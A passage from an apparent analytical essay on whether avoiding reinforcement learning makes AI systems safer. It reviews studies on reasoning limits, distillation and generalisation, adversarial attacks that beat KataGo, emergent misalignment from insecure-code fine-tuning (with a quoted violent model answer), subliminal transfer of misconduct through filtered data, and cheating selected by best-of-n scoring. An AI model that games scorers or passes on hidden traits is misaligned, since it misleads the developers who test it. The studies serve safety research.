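The losses may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and training samples eight answers, there is an 8% chance that any of them is right, so the model may settle on a wrong approach before it produces a correct one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues thought that larger training runs and tasks with many steps might produce new abilities, so their results do not set a limit on RL in general. In games such as Go, RL has found strategies that no human had demonstrated.

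For someone deciding whether to avoid RL, how often a model succeeds may matter more than whether RL adds strictly new abilities. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a user needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Those attempts are of little use unless the user also has a way to recognise a correct answer.

Heavy sampling also brings back the pressure to cheat. The coding model in the earlier example cheated on 1% of its attempts and scored higher when it did. A developer who always kept the best-scoring of 256 attempts would end up with a cheating program 92% of the time, even without training the model on reward. Replacing RL with this much selection would preserve little of the safety that avoiding RL was meant to provide.

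### Copying a model trained by RL

Distillation can teach a smaller model solutions it would almost never have found by itself. Yue and colleagues compared two models built from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, one trained directly by RL and the other on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The distilled model performed well above the base model however many attempts they allowed, while the RL-trained model's advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that distillation can give relatively small models better reasoning than direct RL does.

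Distillation can also need less computing than RL. Verma cites a report by Qwen's developers that on-policy distillation reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing that RL needed. That figure excludes the computing needed to train the teacher model.

DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL, so the abilities of models distilled from it still depend on RL, even if the company distilling them uses none in its own training. If nobody used RL, developers would need either another source of equally good solutions or the more capable base models that Greenblatt expects.

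### Changed rules and new subjects

The cost of avoiding RL may appear only when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rules each time. Each task had a version in text and one with images:

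| Task under the new rules | Before further training | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance slightly on the card task and more on navigation, while supervised training reduced it in every case. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a loss of spatial reasoning alone. The model had probably learned to answer with a compass direction whatever the prompt asked for. Even in this study, RL depended on demonstrations, because the model first needed some supervised training to answer consistently in a usable format.

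Later work attributes the weaker generalisation of supervised training more to the demonstrations than to the training method. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long written reasoning, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that, with suitable data, ordinary supervised training can generalise as well as RL or better.

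The most careful comparison is by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training with one correct answer per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. However, RL had sampled eight answers for every problem, so the researchers enlarged the supervised dataset to match:

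- With about 39,000 answers, the number that RL had got right, supervised training came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 138,000 answers, the total that RL had sampled, it did about as well as RL. Most of these answers were wrong, but they may have contained useful steps.
- With the same number of answers and a better mixture of sources, it did better than RL.

Part of the original gap may have come from answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2 and the RL-trained model 45.7, but a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers scored only 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the fine-tuned model probably did not state its choices in the expected form. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the RL-trained and fine-tuned models' averages.

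The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model that RL had already trained on the same problems. Hou and colleagues therefore show that a model can generalise well without RL in its own training, but not that developers could have produced such good data without RL. Demonstrations from a somewhat weaker but similar model worked better than those from a stronger one, so developers cannot assume that the strongest available model will produce the best demonstrations.

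### Driving and computing at run time

Avoiding RL need not reduce performance in driving, at least in simulation. *CaRL* (2025) compares planners in the simulator CARLA. Their scores rise with the distance completed and fall with collisions and other violations. A planner that followed hand-written rules had the highest score, 73, and completed all of its routes. The new RL planner scored highest among the learned planners, but only 2 points above the best imitation planner. An earlier RL planner had scored 42 points less than the new one, so how engineers set up RL affected the score far more than the choice between RL and imitation.

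The rule-based planner's lead may not carry over to real roads. *CaRL* suggests that the planner is better viewed as a source of training examples for imitation planners. A developer could use it that way and avoid RL entirely if the examples covered enough situations.

RL had a clearer advantage in computation, as the RL planners needed less of it while driving than the rule-based and imitation planners, mainly because their networks were smaller. Planning with an explicit model can require even more. A planner that compares 1,000 plans of 20 steps each must make 20,000 predictions before every action, or 200,000 a second if it acts ten times a second. A trained policy runs its network once per action, because the search happened during training. On a drone with a small battery, this difference could determine which method is practical.

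### Tasks that need RL least

Good demonstrations reduce the need for RL most when they show everything the system must do, including when to decline or recover from a mistake. The demonstrations of counterexamples were incomplete because they never showed a true theorem. Steering within a lane is easier to demonstrate fully because a team can record both ordinary driving and deliberate corrections from the edge of the road. Imitation also suits tasks whose goal is to resemble human work, such as following a house style, because success means matching the demonstrations.

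An accurate model can replace both demonstrations and rewards if the computer can search it in time. With ten possible actions at each step, looking five steps ahead means comparing 100,000 sequences, which is feasible, but looking 20 steps ahead means comparing $10^{20}$. Go's exact rules provide a perfect model, but RL was still valuable because the search is so large. Heating a room or stabilising a small aircraft is much easier, since engineers can often write good equations and only need to plan a short way ahead.

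RL matters less for short tasks because a supervised model's errors have little time to compound. A developer can often use the supervised model as it is, or take a few samples and check them. In fiction, where answers are long, Damani and colleagues found that supervised training produced stories that lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops.

Some tasks are so hard that RL improves performance only a little. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* notes that RL often stalls on harder problems unless it starts from strong demonstrations. Verma had this problem when training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects. Training collapsed at first, and the model still did not learn after he stabilised it, so he turned to distillation from a stronger teacher.

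## Whether systems trained without reinforcement learning are robust

Giving up some performance might be worthwhile if systems trained without RL were more robust to attacks or new conditions. Systems trained with RL can fail badly under attack, even when they normally play a game far better than any human. But supervised training has also produced serious failures, some of which are hard to predict by reading the training data.

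### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and it played only legal moves.

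The attacker's first strategy got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. After they trained it again, it used a second strategy, which was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

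This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, even though it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

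KataGo plans with the exact rules of Go, so errors in a world model cannot explain these losses. But its search cannot play every line to the end, so it uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. More search made the attack less successful but did not prevent it.

### Defences since the first attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. By the rule of three, the attacker's true win rate was probably below about 6%. This result applied only to an attacker that did not adapt. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits.

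Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
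| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new weakness that did not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat most earlier attackers almost every time, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing beat it.

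The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that another attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. These figures are for networks from 2023 and 2024, and later versions may do better.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. However, in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the attack's developers report that training differently designed networks on KataGo's existing games, without new self-play, brought no improvement. They consider this result hard to interpret because those games also came from self-play.

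Supervised networks are also vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues note that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool even the best image classifiers, which usually learn from labels. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that predict the next move in a board game. After the moves $h$, the attacker chooses the legal move $a$ that maximises

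$$\max_{b\notin W(h,a)} M(b\mid h,a),$$

where $W(h,a)$ is the set of legal replies and $M$ is the model's probability for reply $b$. Suppose 99 of 100 possible moves leave every illegal reply with a probability below 0.1%, but one move raises an illegal reply to 30%. A tester who chose moves at random would usually miss it, whereas this attacker would choose it every time.

### Broad misconduct from insecure code

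In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised training, without rewards, to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational, so security flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The model may have learned from the apparent intent behind the answers, which an auditor looking only for faulty code would not assess.

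*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misconduct in about 20% of answers to eight questions, which the team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is a fairer estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, they trained one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the two. In one prompt, they asked the models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

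Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. The misaligned behavior usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

Stopping training early did not always remove the problem. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of the large model Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, deteriorating about as much as its copy trained on secure code. Models that behave well on ordinary questions can therefore still differ under attack.

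Reward can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that supervised training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair led to broad misconduct, but training on good advice did not. They then used RL to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned, even though a score gives a model much less information than a written answer does. They suggest that general misconduct is easy to teach, perhaps because the original model already represents it.

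However, RL produced stronger misconduct in a model without safety training than in the ordinary version, while supervised training produced similar misconduct in both. The starting model may therefore matter more in RL, which can reinforce only behavior that the model produces during training.

The OpenAI researchers also found ways to detect and reverse the problem. One pattern of internal activity, which they linked to a "toxic persona", appeared in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before sampled answers revealed any misconduct. Fine-tuning on about 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misconduct caused by insecure code. Inspecting the network can therefore reveal problems that reading its training examples does not, whichever training method the developers used.

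### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder problem for anyone auditing data. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers then named that animal as its favourite more often. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model.

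A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. If the student learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs by reducing the squared difference, its first training step is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \|J\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

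Here $J$ describes how the outputs change with each weight. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. This is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights. The calculation does not show how much of the trait will transfer, which depends on the data and the training method.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a LoRA of width 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In the models they tested, animal preferences transferred best at intermediate widths and not at all when training changed every weight.

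The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but 0.9% under Qwen's default one, compared with 8.9% before training. This dependence makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, but a tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the training had not worked.

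More serious traits can transfer too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and then used them to train students on harmless prompts. Another model removed misaligned answers from the teachers' output. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose original misconduct rate was 6.7%, the average rates were:

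| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own answers (on-policy distillation) | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities for each token | 71.5% | 28.0% or 31.8% |

The paper gives two figures for the last entry. The teachers misbehaved 83.3% of the time, so supervised training passed on much of their misconduct through answers that a filter had judged acceptable, and on-policy distillation passed on more. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token misbehaved 21.8% of the time, even when the text consisted of correct, published solutions to maths problems.

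The filter may have missed subtle signs of misconduct in the general answers, but that is a less convincing explanation for the results with the published solutions. All the students started from the same model as their teachers, and Askin and colleagues also used LoRA. Their results therefore do not show that the effect would persist under full fine-tuning, which eliminated it in the experiments by Nief and colleagues.

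A record of which model produced or scored the data may be as important to an auditor as the data themselves. A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher with a different starting model from the student's, but distillation experiments by Prasanna and colleagues suggest that this may also make the teacher's hidden behaviour harder to expose.

### What models forget

A model can also become less reliable by losing earlier abilities during fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared RL and supervised versions that did equally well on the new task. The RL versions kept most of their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost much more. The RL training used only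 a success score as its reward, without a KL penalty.

How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. The researchers trained a small network to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity (odd or even). Suppose the original network gives even digits a total probability of 50% for some image, but gives the digit 0 only 1%. The nearest policy that always names an even digit keeps the relative odds of the even digits, and its KL divergence from the original is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Matching demonstrations that always use 0 would require a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

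RL tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it reinforces answers the model already gives, while demonstrations may come from a more distant solution. But when the researchers chose demonstrations that required the smallest possible change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on an RL model's answers also matched RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns, and a developer can get it without using reward directly.

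This weakens the case for avoiding RL, because a model that changes less is more likely to keep the properties that testers checked earlier. It does not make those tests sufficient, because the experiments measured general abilities, not safety, and in Shen's experiments RL greatly increased rule-breaking on particular tasks.

### Robots outside their demonstrations

Robots trained by imitation perform worse under distribution shift, even when nobody is attacking them. Many robot policies learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested one of these, π0.5, on tasks for two simulated arms. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate by 63.6% relative to the original, nearly as much as the 72.2% cut from removing the instruction altogether.

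Another policy, ACT, lost less than 1% with paraphrased instructions. The researchers suspect it ignores language, since it did just as well with random words. A robot that ignores its instructions passes this test but would fail if someone gave it a different job in the same scene.

Starting positions can matter as much as wording. The policy in *APT* (2026) succeeded in 96.1% of standard simulated tasks and 93.6% when the lighting changed, but only 63.1% when the robot started in a different state. This pattern fits the earlier analysis of compounding errors.

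Newer policies have reduced some of these losses. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports 97.4% success on the same standard tasks, 94.5% with changed cameras, and 91.7% with changed instructions. On another benchmark, success fell only from 75.8% to 69.4% when the surroundings varied at random. Policies trained by imitation are therefore not inherently weak under changed conditions.

Policies trained by imitation can fail even when their surroundings stay the same. *AffordSim* (2026) kept the lighting and background constant and varied only the position of objects, but the best imitation policies still succeeded less than 30% of the time on hard tasks. Two of them, including π0.5, picked up objects in at least 93% of attempts, but the policies often failed at the precise alignment and long sequences of movements that followed.

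### Which failures come from reward

A good way to test whether reinforcement learning causes a failure is to train the same behaviour with and without it. OpenAI's experiments did this with bad advice, and both methods produced models that misbehaved broadly, so the spread from bad advice to other misconduct does not depend on reward. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, does not need reward either. Image classifiers trained on labels are generally vulnerable to deliberate attacks, as Go programs are, though the Go programs' errors with rings of stones may be partly due to self-play.

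Avoiding RL removes the pressure to exploit a faulty scorer, except when developers select demonstrations by score. Forgetting and errors in situations the demonstrations do not cover are more serious problems for supervised training, but better data can reduce both.

None of these studies compares how well RL-trained and supervised fine-tuned language models resist adversarial prompts. Researchers could add this test to the comparison of training methods proposed earlier, giving attackers the same computing budget for each model. The attackers should also be free to adapt, because KataGo's defences usually held against the attacks its developers had trained it on and failed against new ones.
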